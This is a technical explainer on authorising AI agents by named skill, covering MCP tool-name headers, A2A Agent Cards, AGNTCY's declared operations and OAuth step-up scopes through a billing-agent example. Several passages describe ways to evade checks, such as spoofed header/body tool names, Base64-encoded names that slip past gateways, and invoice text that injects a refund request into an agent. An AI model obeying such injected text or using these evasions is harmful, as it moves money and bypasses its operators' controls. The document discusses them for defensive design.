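# Access control for AI agents by named skill

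## What does it mean to authorise a skill instead of an endpoint?

Access control is the branch of computer security that governs who may do what to which things. For most of its history, the "who" has been a person or a program that runs the same steps every time. In an AI agent, a language model chooses the steps and carries them out through other software. Agents complicate access control because an agent, or a server that offers tools to agents, often puts many different actions behind one network address. Some are harmless and others move money or destroy data, but a rule about the address treats them all alike.

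Authorisation by named skill is an attempt to base access rules on the action an agent requests rather than the endpoint it calls. A *named skill* is a unit of work that an agent or server offers under a stable name, such as `look-up-invoice`. An *endpoint* is a network address, with its path and method, to which a program sends a request. Firewalls and web gateways have enforced endpoint rules for decades, so the case for anything new depends on what those rules cannot control.

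### Subject, action and resource

Authentication establishes who is making a request, and authorisation decides whether to grant it. IETF's *AI-Auth* (2026), an internet standards draft, treats an agent like any other running software that needs an identifier and credentials. The tools and services it contacts first authenticate it, then determine whether it may have the access it requests. These checks are separate, so a customer-support agent can prove its identity and still not be authorised to close a customer's account.

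An authorisation decision depends on a subject (who is asking), an action (what they want to do) and a resource (what they want to do it to). A policy allows or denies each combination. Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software across clusters of machines, writes its own permissions in this form, and its provisional proposal *Tool Authorization in Agentic Networking* sketches how the form could be extended to agents. In the proposal's example, a server named `mcp-server1` offers two functions, `add` and `subtract`. One rule has the server as its resource and `subtract` as its verb (the action), and a second record ties that rule to an account named `sa2`. The account may then call `subtract` but not `add`, although both functions share an address.

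Of the three inputs, a skill can be either the action or the resource. In the Kubernetes sketch, the skill is the action and the whole server is the resource. IETF's *OAuth Scope Aggregation* (2026) instead describes the protected resources as callable units of functionality, which makes the skill the resource and leaves "invoke" as the only action. In both cases, the rule omits what a billing clerk would call the resource, such as a particular invoice or customer's account, unless somebody adds it.

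### Where endpoint rules work

A web request starts with a method, such as GET (fetch), POST (submit) or DELETE, and a path, which identifies the resource the method acts on. If a web API gives each operation its own combination of method and path, these identify both the action and the resource without anyone having to read the request body.

The *API permissions reference* from Stripe, a payments company, is a long table that matches each method and path to a permission. Fetching an invoice is a GET on `/v1/invoices/{id}` and needs the permission `invoice_read`. Voiding the same invoice is a POST to `/v1/invoices/{id}/void` and needs `invoice_write`. Deleting a connected account is a DELETE on `/v1/accounts/{id}` and needs `connected_account_write`. A business can create a key that carries only `invoice_read`, and whoever holds it can look at invoices but not void them. The permission depends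 on the path as well as the method. Previewing an invoice, for example, is also a POST but needs only `invoice_read`.

Because the distinction is visible on the outside of the request, general-purpose network software can enforce it without any billing-specific logic. The Kubernetes proposal surveys some of this software. Kubernetes' NetworkPolicy filters by IP address and port and cannot read packet contents. Istio, which controls traffic between services, can also filter by HTTP method and path, so an administrator can allow GET and refuse DELETE, or open a public path and close an administrative one. That is often precise enough for an API laid out like Stripe's.

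### One address, many skills

Two protocols now carry much of the traffic between agents and the things they use, and neither lays out its addresses in Stripe's way.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024, links AI applications to outside services and data, as IBM's *What is A2A protocol (Agent2Agent)?* explains. An MCP server offers *MCP tools*, named functions that an agent can call. Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026), the part of the specification that governs calls over the web, requires each server to provide a single endpoint path and each client to send every message there as a POST. The specification's sample calls to a weather tool and a database query tool both begin `POST /mcp`. The tool's name is in the body of the request and, since the July 2026 revision, also in a header. The single address is older than that revision, since Model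 Context Protocol's *2026 07 28 release candidate* (2026) shows `POST /mcp` in its examples from both before and after the change.

Stripe offers many of the same operations both as endpoints and as skills. According to its *Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, an agent can retrieve an invoice, void one, create a refund or cancel a subscription through one server at one address. Because these operations share an address, a proxy or anything else outside the server can't use the address, or Stripe's table of methods and paths, to decide which ones to allow. Stripe itself can still tell the operations apart, and it lets customers create agent keys with only the permissions an agent needs.

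The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) connects agents to other agents. Google launched it in April 2025 and has since donated it to the Linux Foundation, according to Google's *Meet the A2Family* (2026). Each A2A agent publishes an *Agent Card*, a document that lists its skills, addresses and security requirements. The sample card in version 0.2.1 of the A2A specification describes a route-planning agent with one URL and two *A2A skills*, one for finding routes through traffic and one for drawing custom maps. Version 1.0, released in March 2026, replaced the single URL with a list. The Agentic AI Foundation notes that the list has one entry per protocol binding, meaning one for each technical format in which the agent accepts messages. The same skills are available at every address, so endpoint rules still can't allow one skill and block another.

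A2A also differs more from an ordinary web API than MCP does, because the content of a message can be plain text. If a customer writes that she has paid twice, the receiving agent might need to look up the payment, issue a refund, or do the first and then the second. *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026), from AGNTCY, a project that builds identity tools for agents, points out that an A2A message has no field that names the skill. The receiving agent therefore has to work out which skills the message calls for.

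### The billing agent

Suppose a company runs a billing agent at one address, with three skills. The skill `look-up-invoice` returns an invoice, `issue-refund` sends money back to a customer, and `close-account` closes a customer's account. Two other agents call the billing agent. The support agent answers customers' questions and only needs to look up invoices. The finance agent needs all three skills.

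| Skill | As an ordinary web request | As a request to the billing agent | Support agent | Finance agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `look-up-invoice` | `GET /invoices/{id}` | `POST /billing` | Yes | Yes |
| `issue-refund` | `POST /refunds` | `POST /billing` | No | Yes |
| `close-account` | `DELETE /accounts/{id}` | `POST /billing` | No | Yes |

An endpoint rule matches only on the caller, the method and the path. These are identical for the support agent's three possible requests, so the rule must allow all three or refuse all three. The company therefore has to either let the support agent close accounts or stop it from reading invoices. Three skills can be combined into 2³ = 8 different sets that a company might want to grant to a caller, but an endpoint rule can express only the full set and the empty one. With twenty skills, there are about a million possible sets, and an endpoint rule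 can still express only those two.

The company could give each skill its own address. This may well be the simplest option when one skill is far more dangerous than the rest. If `close-account` moves to a separate agent, the old endpoint rule can control access to it again. However, the work grows with the number of skills. MCP requires a single endpoint path per server, so separate addresses mean separate servers, each with its own deployment and credentials. An A2A agent split into three needs three Agent Cards, and callers must know which of the three agents to ask, which is awkward when the request is a sentence that might need two of them.

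Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1*, a reference for the version of A2A that Google hosts, includes a "tenant" field for operators who serve several agents behind one A2A address. An endpoint rule cannot distinguish between agents that share an address, or between their skills.

### What A2A proposed in 2025

OAuth, the web's standard method for giving a program limited access without sharing a password, is the usual candidate for carrying finer permissions. An authorisation server issues an access token, which the program attaches to its requests. The token carries *scopes*, labels that say what kind of access it gives. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) makes authorisation optional, but its rules for servers that support it assign different web error codes to the two kinds of failure: 401 for an invalid or expired token, and 403 for a valid token whose scopes are insufficient.

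Scopes can solve the single-address problem only if somebody defines them at the level of skills, and many are far broader. In the Google Cloud reference, SendMessage, the method by which a client gives an A2A agent work, requires either of two service-wide scopes, plus permission to run a session. These requirements are the same for every skill. If a billing agent had the same requirements, the company would still have to allow all three skills or none. The reference calls skills "largely a descriptive concept", which is a fair account of their role in access control there.

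A2A's 2025 enterprise guidance described a finer use of scopes, called "Skill-Based Authorization", in which servers can control access to each skill advertised in the Agent Card. For example, particular OAuth scopes might let an authenticated client invoke some skills but not others. With the billing agent, the support agent would get a token valid only for `look-up-invoice`, and the finance agent would get one valid for all three skills. Both agents would still use the same address.

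The guidance suggests this only tentatively, using "can" and "might" rather than "MUST", the protocol's term for a binding requirement. Version 0.2.1 of the A2A specification is no firmer. It leaves authorisation to each implementation and lists four things a server may base it on: the skill requested, the actions attempted within a task, policies on data access, and OAuth scopes. In that version, a card's author could not attach a security requirement to a skill, because the skill entry had fields only for an identifier, a name, a description, tags, examples and media types. The card could therefore declare what a caller needed to contact the agent, but not what it needed to request a refund.

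Version 0.3.0 of the A2A specification, released in July 2025, added a security field to the skill entry, and version 1.0 kept it. Skill-based authorisation is still optional, however. AGNTCY reports that the specification leaves each agent to define its own authorisation boundaries, so a caller cannot assume that any given agent authorises by skill. Agentic Portal's *Enterprise Implementation of A2A*, an unofficial copy of later guidance, states that scopes "should" grant access to certain skills, where the 2025 text used "might", but one changed verb in an unofficial copy is weak evidence that the guidance has become stricter.

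### Invoking a skill and what the skill may do

The item that follows skill-based authorisation in the 2025 guidance is much stricter. An agent that works with databases, tools or other back-end systems "acts as a gatekeeper" and must enforce authorisation before it takes sensitive actions or opens sensitive data there. The two items concern different subjects, though people describe both as permissions on skills. Skill-based authorisation determines whether the support agent may invoke `look-up-invoice`. The stricter item covers what the billing agent may read or change in the company's database, which it accesses with its own credentials while running the skill.

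A company can correctly limit which skills an agent may invoke and still give the agent that performs them far too much access. Suppose the support agent has permission only for `look-up-invoice`, while the billing agent uses a single database login that can read every invoice and issue refunds. The support agent passes the invocation check, but its message might ask for the invoice of a customer unrelated to the case, or the invoice might contain text that tricks the billing agent's language model into starting a refund. The invocation check stops neither, because the support agent is entitled to use the skill and the skill rule has no way to specify which invoice it may request.

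The company could just as easily make the opposite mistake, restricting `look-up-invoice` to a read-only login without controlling who may call it. No wording of a request could then make the skill move money, but any caller that could reach the billing agent could still read customers' invoices.

Different parties can make the two checks. A gateway between the support agent and the billing agent can make the invocation check if it can tell which skill the support agent is requesting. The A2A guidance describes agents as "opaque", meaning that they do not share their memory or tools with one another, so neither the caller nor a gateway can observe `look-up-invoice` querying the database. The billing agent or the systems underneath it must therefore enforce any limits on a running skill.

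The word "skill" also has another meaning that is easily confused with both. Stripe offers installable "skills" alongside its MCP tools. These are skill packages, folders of instructions that an agent loads to learn a procedure. A skill package can shape what an agent tries to do, but the support agent could not ask the billing agent to perform one.

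## How does a checkpoint know which skill is being requested?

Only a component that can recognise a refund request can enforce a rule such as "the support agent may not issue refunds". This component, the *enforcement point*, checks each request against policy and then stops it or passes it on. It may be a gateway on the network between two programs, or code inside the program that receives the request. The enforcement point can read the tool's name in an MCP request, but an A2A message need not name a skill.

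Suppose the company offers its three billing skills both as tools on an MCP server and as skills of the A2A billing agent. A customer has paid invoice 8841 twice, and another agent asks for a £40 refund.

### The refund in MCP

MCP messages use JSON-RPC, a format in which each request is a small JSON object with a method and its parameters. To run a tool, the client sends the method `tools/call` with the tool's name and arguments. Under the revision of 28 July 2026, the refund call looks like this, leaving out some metadata that the body must also carry:

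```http
POST /mcp HTTP/1.1
Mcp-Name: issue-refund
Mcp-Method: tools/call
Content-Type: application/json
MCP-Protocol-Version: 2026-07-28

{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 1,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "issue-refund",
    "arguments": { "invoice": "8841", "amount_pence": 4000 }
  }
}
```

The tool's name appears twice in a Model Context Protocol (MCP) request, in the `Mcp-Name` header and in the body under `params.name`. The server acts on the copy in the body, which earlier versions of MCP also had. The `Mcp-Name` and `Mcp-Method` headers are new and come from SEP-2243, a proposal to change the MCP specification.

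Every request must have an `Mcp-Method` header. Only requests to call a tool, read a resource or fetch a prompt also need `Mcp-Name`. A gateway has to read the two headers together because, if the billing server offered a prompt template called `issue-refund` alongside the tool, a request for either would have the same `Mcp-Name`.

### Why the name moved into a header

SEP-2243 was mainly about routing. A large service uses a load balancer to spread requests over many machines, and the load balancer had to decrypt each MCP request and parse the whole JSON body to find out which tool it called. Cloudflare's *The next generation of MCP* explains that gateways also had to parse the body, even to distinguish a tool call from a request to list the tools.

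Security rules were also hard to enforce. Körbächer (2026), in *A platform team's guide to MCP 7-28*, imagines a security team that wants to limit each customer to ten database queries a minute and to block test machines from running queries in one region. Enforcing that meant extracting the tool's name and an argument from the request body, which he says most web application firewalls could not do. In most of the cases he has seen, nobody wrote such rules and the traffic went through unchecked. With the headers, enforcing the same rules only requires comparing header values.

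A gateway that reads the `Mcp-Name` header doesn't have to parse the request body, but it must still decrypt the request, because encrypted web traffic hides headers as well as bodies. The headers therefore don't remove the need for decryption, which the proposal lists among the drawbacks of the old arrangement.

The name could have gone into the URL instead, for example as `POST /mcp/issue-refund`. That would have allowed the kind of endpoint rules that suit Stripe's ordinary API. The proposal lists some advantages of this design, including that popular web frameworks route by path with little configuration and that servers usually log URLs by default. It uses headers largely for compatibility. Paths would have required a major update to every existing MCP server, and perhaps two sets of addresses during the changeover, while headers keep the single endpoint. Most load balancers, rate limiters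 and firewalls can already act on headers.

A server can also require clients to copy particular arguments into headers. If the billing server marks `amount_pence` in its definition of `issue-refund`, the client must add a header such as `Mcp-Param-Amount: 4000`. A gateway could then treat large refunds differently from small ones. The amount is in whole pence because the specification allows integers, strings and booleans here, but not the general number type, which includes decimals. Intermediaries can read these headers, so the proposal advises servers not to mark passwords, tokens or personal data.

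### When the header and the body disagree

Suppose the support agent, which may only look up invoices, sends a call with `look-up-invoice` in the header and `issue-refund` in the body. A gateway that reads only headers would let the call through, and a server that reads only the body would then issue the refund. The final text of the revision (Model Context Protocol, 2026) therefore requires any server that processes the body to reject a request whose headers do not match the body. A missing header also counts as a failure, so the support agent cannot avoid the check by omitting `Mcp-Name`.

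The server returns HTTP status 400 with an error named `HeaderMismatch` and does not run the tool. If the mismatch is in a copied argument, the client should fetch the tool list again and retry, in case the tool's definition has changed. The error code is -32020, but it was -32001 in the original proposal, and Körbächer found the old code still in the documentation for MCP's C# SDK. The discrepancy matters to anyone writing an alert for spoofed requests.

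In *MCP goes stateless with headers. Do you need an MCP-native data plane?*, Posta tries such a call on agentgateway, a gateway that reads bodies as well as headers. The call's header names a harmless tool called `echo`, but its body names `printEnv`, which would print the server's environment variables, including any secrets in them. The gateway rejects the call before it reaches the server. Posta, writing on the product's own blog, concludes that a proxy that reads only headers is "actively unsafe".

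That claim is too strong if the server behind the proxy follows the specification, because the server would reject the same call. Posta's test shows that a gateway caught the mismatch, but it doesn't show that a server would miss it. However, pgEdge's *mcp spec compliance* describes a server that compares headers with bodies only for requests that use the new revision. It doesn't check older-style requests, because they aren't supposed to have these headers. A client could send an older-style call with a false `Mcp-Name`, and a gateway that didn't compare the header with the body would accept the false name.

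The specification therefore advises gateways that enforce policy on these headers to check `MCP-Protocol-Version` first and refuse a request if the version is older or absent. Körbächer's sample configuration includes this check. The check blocks old-style requests, but the gateway still depends on the server to compare the headers with the request body. Agentgateway makes that comparison itself whenever a header is present, whatever the version.

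Encoding can also let a blocked name through a gateway. Headers can hold only plain characters, so clients must convert names containing any others to Base64, which represents text in plain characters, and put the result between the markers `=?base64?` and `?=`. The server decodes the name before comparing it with the body. The specification's list of validation failures doesn't include encoding a name unnecessarily, so `=?base64?aXNzdWUtcmVmdW5k?=` would pass the server's check as `issue-refund`. A gateway that blocks only the literal text `issue-refund` would let the encoded name through. A gateway that decodes first would catch it, and one that passes only a list of approved names would refuse it whether or not it decodes.

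### What a matching header establishes

SEP-2243 forbids gateways and servers from relying on the header values as "trusted input for security-sensitive decisions", because the values come from the tool call and a malicious client or a manipulated language model may have chosen them. This seems to undo part of the document's purpose, since it also lists authorisation products and web firewalls that could use the headers.

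The warning makes sense because identifying a tool doesn't establish the caller's right to use it. Once some component has checked that the header matches the body, `Mcp-Name: issue-refund` reliably identifies the tool that the server will run. Evidence that the caller may run it has to come from the caller's credentials and the company's policy. The same applies to arguments copied into headers. An account number in a header may match the body and still belong to somebody else, so the proposal requires a separate check against the user's permissions.

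A gateway that reads only headers can also refuse a call more safely than it can allow one. If it refuses a call labelled `issue-refund`, the worst outcome is that it has blocked a mislabelled lookup. Allowing a call labelled `look-up-invoice` is safe only if a later check compares the label with the body.

All of this applies to MCP over the web. A client and server on the same machine can instead exchange messages through standard input and output. These messages have no headers, so an enforcement point has to read the body.

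### The refund in A2A

The same request to the A2A billing agent could look like this:

```json
{
  "message": {
    "messageId": "msg-204",
    "role": "ROLE_USER",
    "parts": [
      { "text": "The customer paid invoice 8841 twice. Please refund the extra £40." }
    ]
  }
}
```

The client sends it with an operation called SendMessage. A2A can run over three technical formats, and Ghumare (2026), in *A2A v1.0*, lists how each one expresses the operation. Two use the method name `SendMessage`, and the ordinary web format uses a POST to `/message:send`. In all three, the operation corresponds to MCP's `tools/call`, and there is no counterpart to `params.name`. Google Cloud's reference gives a message eight fields:

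| Field | Contents |
|---|---|
| `messageId` | The sender's identifier for this message |
| `contextId` | The conversation it belongs to |
| `taskId` | The existing task it belongs to, if any |
| `role` | Whether the client or the agent sent it |
| `parts` | The content, as text, a file, a URL or structured data |
| `metadata` | Any additional information |
| `extensions` | The protocol extensions it uses |
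| `referenceTaskIds` | Other tasks that give background |

A client could put a skill's name in `metadata` or in a structured part, but the protocol has no dedicated field for it and doesn't require the receiving agent to look there. The task the agent opens in response has no such field either. The protocol defines skill identifiers only on the Agent Card. An agent can use the card to attach security requirements to the `issue-refund` skill, but callers can still ask for refunds without sending that identifier.

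The skills listed on an Agent Card help a caller decide which agent to contact. Agentic AI Foundation's *What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production* describes how Eon, a cloud data company, uses the list. Eon's software turns each card into a single tool for its coordinating model and uses the skills and their example questions as the tool's description, so the model chooses an agent rather than a skill. Eon's engineers distinguish MCP from A2A by who decides what an answer means, which is the caller in MCP and the agent that receives the question in A2A.

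So the billing agent's language model will usually have to infer the skill. This is easy with the sample message, because the caller asks for a refund outright. If the message had ended "please sort this out", the billing agent might have issued a refund or only reported what it found. Its choice could depend on the model, its instructions and the contents of the invoice. Which skill the caller requested may not be settled until the work is under way.

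### A gateway between two agents

A gateway between the support agent and the billing agent can identify the caller, the agent being called and the operation, SendMessage. It can't tell from these whether the message asks for a refund, so, like an endpoint rule, it can only allow the caller to use all of the billing agent's skills or none of them.

The gateway could read the text using a keyword search or a language model, but it would then act on one interpretation of the message while the billing agent acted on another. SEP-2243 was meant to prevent this kind of mismatch in MCP, where a program can check for one by comparing two strings, but A2A has no second string to compare. The text may also not be enough to identify the skill. A later message in the same task might contain only "Yes, go ahead", which can't be understood without the earlier messages, and a part might hold a link to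 a file that the gateway has not opened.

The alternative is to wait until a name appears in a request. If the billing agent pays refunds by calling a tool on an MCP server, the call includes the tool's name, and an enforcement point there can check it. AGNTCY's own access-control product works this way. Administrators list the tools an agent may call, such as `gmail_find_email`, and can require a person's approval for some of them. AGNTCY's example is a group of agents that diagnose a slow online checkout. Every check possible today takes place at an MCP server, and nothing is enforced between the agents themselves.

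A check at the MCP server comes late, because the billing agent may already have made several other calls. The server may also have no information about which agent started the job. It receives the refund call from the billing agent, which is allowed to pay refunds. The server cannot apply a rule about the support agent unless something passes along that agent's identity.

### AGNTCY's declared operation

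In August 2026, AGNTCY proposed a way to put the name of the skill into an A2A request. The proposal uses A2A's system of extensions, optional additions that each have a web address as an identifier. An agent would list the extension on its Agent Card, and a client would switch it on with a header called `A2A-Extensions`. The client would then declare the operation in the message's metadata. Adapted from AGNTCY's example to the refund, the declaration would look like this:

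```json
"metadata": {
  "https://example.org/a2a/declared-operation/v1": {
    "skillId": "issue-refund",
    "actions": ["refund"],
    "resources": ["invoice:8841"]
  }
}
```

This would give a gateway a name to check without changing A2A. It would also identify the particular invoice, a detail that a rule about skills alone leaves out.

The caller writes the declaration, so it deserves no more trust than an MCP header. AGNTCY therefore allows a declaration only to narrow what the caller may already do. If P is the set of skills the caller has permission to use and D is the set it declares, its authority for the request is P ∩ D, the skills in both sets. A caller thus gains nothing by declaring a skill outside P. Without this rule, anyone could obtain a refund by declaring `issue-refund`.

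The receiving agent still has to check which skills the work will use. If W is the set of those skills, the agent should go ahead only when W ⊆ P ∩ D, meaning that every skill in W is both permitted and declared. Otherwise it should reject the message or move the task to `TASK_STATE_AUTH_REQUIRED`, where an A2A task waits for authorisation. If the caller is itself working for another agent, it can pause its own task in the same way, so that the authorisation request passes back up the chain to a person who can answer it.

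### Declaring a lookup and asking for a refund

The rule can be tested with callers whose declarations do not match their messages. In each case below, the message text is a refund request.

| Caller | Permitted skills (P) | Declared skill (D) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support agent | `look-up-invoice` | `look-up-invoice` | Refuse |
| Support agent | `look-up-invoice` | `issue-refund` | Refuse |
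| Finance agent | All three | `look-up-invoice` | Refuse, or pause for approval |
| Finance agent | All three | `issue-refund` | Allow |

If the support agent declares a lookup but asks for a refund, a gateway that checks only the declaration will pass the message. The billing agent should then notice that the work requires `issue-refund`, which the support agent has no permission to use, and refuse. The declaration adds no protection in this case, and if the billing agent relied on the gateway instead of checking permissions itself, the customer would get the refund. The declaration is more useful when the support agent honestly declares `issue-refund`, because the gateway can refuse the message before the billing agent sees it.

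The finance agent's false declaration is more interesting because its permissions do cover refunds. Suppose it is checking a batch of invoices, and one contains hidden text that tricks its language model into asking for a refund. If the finance agent's message still declares only `look-up-invoice`, the billing agent has reason to refuse a refund it would otherwise have paid. This works only if the attacker can't influence the declaration. If the model writes the declaration as well as the text, it can be tricked into declaring `issue-refund` too. It would be safer for ordinary code to set the declaration for the whole job at the start, before the model reads any invoices.

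The billing agent also has a harder comparison to make than an MCP server does. The MCP server compares two copies of the same name, but the billing agent has to interpret prose, perhaps with the same model that the prose is meant to mislead. AGNTCY's proposal also has the agent enforce its policy against the work it actually performs, which allows an exact comparison. If the billing agent's code links its payment tool to `issue-refund`, any attempt to use that tool under a declaration of `look-up-invoice` is a mismatch, whatever the message said.

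An agent that does not support the extension ignores the declaration and behaves as it does today. AGNTCY treats this as an orderly fallback, which is true as long as nothing else relies on the declaration. But if a gateway allows messages because they declare a harmless skill, and the receiving agent ignores declarations, nothing checks whether the work matches the declared skill. Old protocol versions create the same weakness in MCP, and it calls for a similar guard. The gateway should rely on a declaration only if the receiving agent's card lists the extension, and even then it depends on the agent to implement the extension properly.

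### Has A2A adopted a field for the skill?

A2A does not appear to have adopted AGNTCY's extension or any other standard way of naming a skill in a request. AGNTCY's proposal noted that no such extension was registered and that the address in its example was a placeholder. The latest specification version it mentions, 1.0.1, dates from May 2026, three months before the proposal. In September, PyTorchKR's *[A2A 알아보기 1편] A2A 프로토콜* (2026), a Korean introduction to the protocol, still gave 1.0.1 as the latest release and said it corrected errors in the text. MuleSoft's *A2A Connector Release Notes* list a release on 2 November that supports version 1.0.0, but this is weaker evidence because products often lag behind specifications.

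A2A's working draft leaves implementers to decide how to identify the requested skill. An implementation that requires authorisation for particular operations must define how to identify them and check them before acting. LiteLLM, a gateway to models and agents, has its own convention. Its documentation page *A2A Agent Card* tells clients to request a skill by adding `skillId` to the message's metadata. LiteLLM forwards this field unchanged for the receiving agent to read. An agent from another supplier might use a different key or none.

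LiteLLM's `skillId` also differs from AGNTCY's declaration in that it selects the skill to run. The documentation has no rule for a message whose text contains a request for something else. The two would also be hard to use together, because LiteLLM gives clients its own edited copy of each Agent Card, which omits the list of supported extensions. A client that relied on this copy couldn't discover that an agent accepted AGNTCY's declarations.

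## How are OAuth scopes attached to individual skills?

An OAuth scope limits a skill only when some component has a record that the skill needs that scope and refuses calls whose tokens lack it. In A2A, the standard place to publish that record is the Agent Card. MCP's tool definitions have no standard field for it, so OpenAI added one for servers that connect to its products.

Suppose the company's authorisation server can issue two scopes, `invoice:read` for looking up invoices and `refund:create` for issuing refunds. The support agent's token has only `invoice:read`.

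### Declaring the scopes a skill needs

On the billing agent's card, the refund skill could carry this declaration:

```json
{
  "id": "issue-refund",
  "name": "Issue refund",
  "description": "Returns a payment to the customer.",
  "tags": ["billing"],
  "securityRequirements": [
    { "schemes": { "company-login": { "list": ["refund:create"] } } }
  ]
}
```

The name `company-login` refers to a login method defined elsewhere in the card, and the inner list gives the scopes that a token from it must carry. The outer list gives alternatives. Google Cloud describes the equivalent list for a whole agent as "an OR of ANDs", meaning that a caller must meet every condition in at least one entry. A card could therefore accept either an OAuth token alone or an API key together with a client certificate. The field is optional on a skill, and *a2a-protocol-types 0.5.0*, a Rust library for A2A, defines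 it as optional.

OpenAI's version is a field called `securitySchemes` on each MCP tool. It began in the documentation for the Apps SDK, OpenAI's kit for building apps inside ChatGPT, and OpenAI's *Authentication* now describes it for servers used by both ChatGPT and Codex. For the refund tool, it would look like this:

```json
{
  "name": "issue-refund",
  "securitySchemes": [
    { "type": "oauth2", "scopes": ["refund:create"] }
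  ]
}
```

The other available type is `noauth`, which lets anyone call the tool without logging in. A tool can list both types. A document search, for example, might return public results to anonymous users and more results to those who log in. A tool without `securitySchemes` inherits the server's default. But OpenAI advises developers to declare the field on every tool, because a shared default makes it hard to change one tool later.

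### Who has to enforce the declaration

Both declarations are advice to the caller. ChatGPT uses `securitySchemes` to decide when to show a login window and which permissions to list in it. A different client could ignore the field and call `issue-refund` with no token, and the refund would go through if the server relied on the declaration alone. OpenAI therefore tells developers that the server must verify the token, its scopes and its intended recipient on every call, whatever the declaration contains. AGNTCY likewise classes A2A's skill requirements as "declarative only". The billing agent has to enforce them, which it can do only after working out which skill a message calls for.

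In MCP, the server has the tool's name and can check it against the token before running anything. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization*, a guide for servers that show interactive apps, has sample code that does this using a list of protected tools. The code looks for the tool's name in the request body, lets calls to public tools through, and refuses calls to protected tools that lack a valid token. The guide recommends a second check inside the tool, in case somebody misconfigures the first.

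The guide calls this "per-tool authorization", but the sample only checks whether the caller has a token, not whether the token's scopes cover the tool. On a billing server built from this sample, the support agent could use its `invoice:read` token to call `issue-refund` as well as `look-up-invoice`.

pcarleton's request for better support, *Server SDK support for scope challenges on tool calls*, lists what a server's developer had to do by hand to check scopes: parse the raw message, match the tool's name, compare scopes and construct the refusal. *feat(server): OAuth scope challenge support (step-up auth)* (SamMorrowDrums, 2026) proposes moving this work into MCP's TypeScript software development kit (SDK). A developer would write `scopes: ["refund:create"]` when registering the tool, and the SDK would compare scopes before the tool runs. The list of required scopes stays inside the server,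 so a caller learns which scope it lacks only when the server refuses a call.

Comparing a token's scopes with those a tool needs can also go wrong, because MCP requires servers to recognise that a broad scope can include a narrower one. Suppose `issue-refund` needs both `invoice:read` and `refund:create`, and the company also has a scope `invoice:write` that includes `invoice:read`. In the proposed SDK, a tool's `required` scopes must all be present. To let the broader scope count, the developer adds a second list, `accepted`, from which any one scope is enough. If the developer lists all three scopes there, the support agent can issue refunds with `invoice:read` alone. SamMorrowDrums acknowledges that the design can fail to challenge a call in such cases, and suggests that developers may always need a way to supply their own logic.

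### From a refused refund to a new token

When a call fails because the token lacks a required scope, the client can request a token with more scopes. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) calls this *step-up authorisation*, and its *Authorization* (2026), part of the July revision, sets out the steps.

To get its original token, the support agent first calls the billing server without one. The server returns a 401 error that names `invoice:read` and gives the address of a document about the server. The client uses that document to find the company's authorisation server. An employee logs in there and approves the request, and the client receives a token that is valid only for the billing server.

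The agent looks up invoice 8841 without trouble. It then tries to refund £40:

1. The client calls `issue-refund` with its `invoice:read` token.
2. The server finds that the token lacks `refund:create`. It does not run the tool, and returns this challenge:

```http
HTTP/1.1 403 Forbidden
WWW-Authenticate: Bearer error="insufficient_scope",
  scope="refund:create",
  resource_metadata="https://billing.example.com/.well-known/oauth-protected-resource",
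  error_description="Permission to issue refunds required"
```

3. The client combines the scope in the challenge with the scopes it has requested before, which gives `invoice:read refund:create`.
4. The client sends the employee back to the authorisation server to approve the combined request. If the server grants it, the client receives a new token.
5. The client repeats the refund call with the new token. If the call keeps failing, the client should stop after a few attempts and treat the refusal as permanent.

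The challenge identifies the scope the call needs, but it doesn't establish whether the support agent should have that scope. If the company never wants this agent to issue refunds, it has to set that rule at the authorisation server. AGNTCY notes that a client's registration can limit the scopes it may request, so the company could bar the support agent from requesting `refund:create` there. Without such a limit, an employee in a hurry could still grant the scope by clicking "Approve".

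When an agent works unattended, there may be nobody to approve the step-up. Under the specification, clients acting for a user should attempt the step-up, while clients acting on their own behalf may give up at once. An overnight support agent that gave up would report that it could not issue the refund.

A server might also refuse a refund until the employee proves again that they are still at the keyboard. WorkOS, which sells login software, points out that MCP has a standard response for missing scope but none for this case. A scope challenge is a poor substitute because it leaves the agent with more authority than before.

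### Where clients and servers disagree

Step-up works only if the client handles the challenge. *MCP step‑up consent not exposed for insufficient scope*, a bug report on the Cursor code editor's forum, describes a client that displayed the error but offered no way to approve the extra scope during the session. The user apparently had to log out and start again. MCP's official Ruby SDK gained the step-up flow only on 13 June 2026, in koic's (2026) change *Re-run OAuth flow on 403 insufficient_scope (step-up)*.

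For a tool-level login in ChatGPT, the server instead returns an ordinary tool result marked as an error, with the challenge in a metadata field called `mcp/www_authenticate`. ChatGPT shows the login window only if the server supplies both this field and the earlier `securitySchemes` declaration. The guide for MCP apps, however, states that the server should send the refusal as an HTTP response, not a tool error. In *Mixed Auth & Scope Escalation Dissonance with MCP Spec*, a developer on OpenAI's forum asked how to reconcile ChatGPT's approach with MCP's 403 response. Developers who want to support both kinds of client may need to implement both challenges.

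OpenAI's placement has one advantage, which is that a server can still send a challenge inside the tool's result after the tool has started. The proposed TypeScript feature can't send a 403 at that point, because the server has to commit to a web status code before the tool starts. For some tools, the required scopes depend on information that arrives only while the tool is running. pcarleton's example is a tool that reads GitHub repositories, where a private repository needs an extra scope and a public one may not. The server learns which kind it is when GitHub responds. The TypeScript proposal leaves this case for later.

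### The client that looped forever

The instruction to combine old and new scopes is recent. *MCP Scope Step-Up Authorization*, by Soormally, an engineer at the API management software company WunderGraph, describes what happened without it in a 2026 test. The test used an example client from MCP's TypeScript SDK and a server whose tools each had their own scopes.

The client connected with the `employees:read` scope and called `get_employees` successfully. It then called `update_employee_mood`, for which the server required `employees:write`. A browser window opened for approval and then kept reopening.

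The cause was a single assignment in the SDK. When the challenge arrived, the client replaced its list of scopes with the new one, so its next token had `employees:write` but no longer had `employees:read`. The next request that needed `employees:read` failed, and the client swapped back. The billing server would produce the same loop for an agent that keeps alternating between lookups and refunds:

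| Event | Scopes if the client replaces | Scopes if the client adds |
|---|---|---|
| First login | `invoice:read` | `invoice:read` |
| Refund refused, client re-authorises | `refund:create` | `invoice:read refund:create` |
| Next lookup | Refused, back to `invoice:read` | Allowed |
| Next refund | Refused, back to `refund:create` | Allowed |

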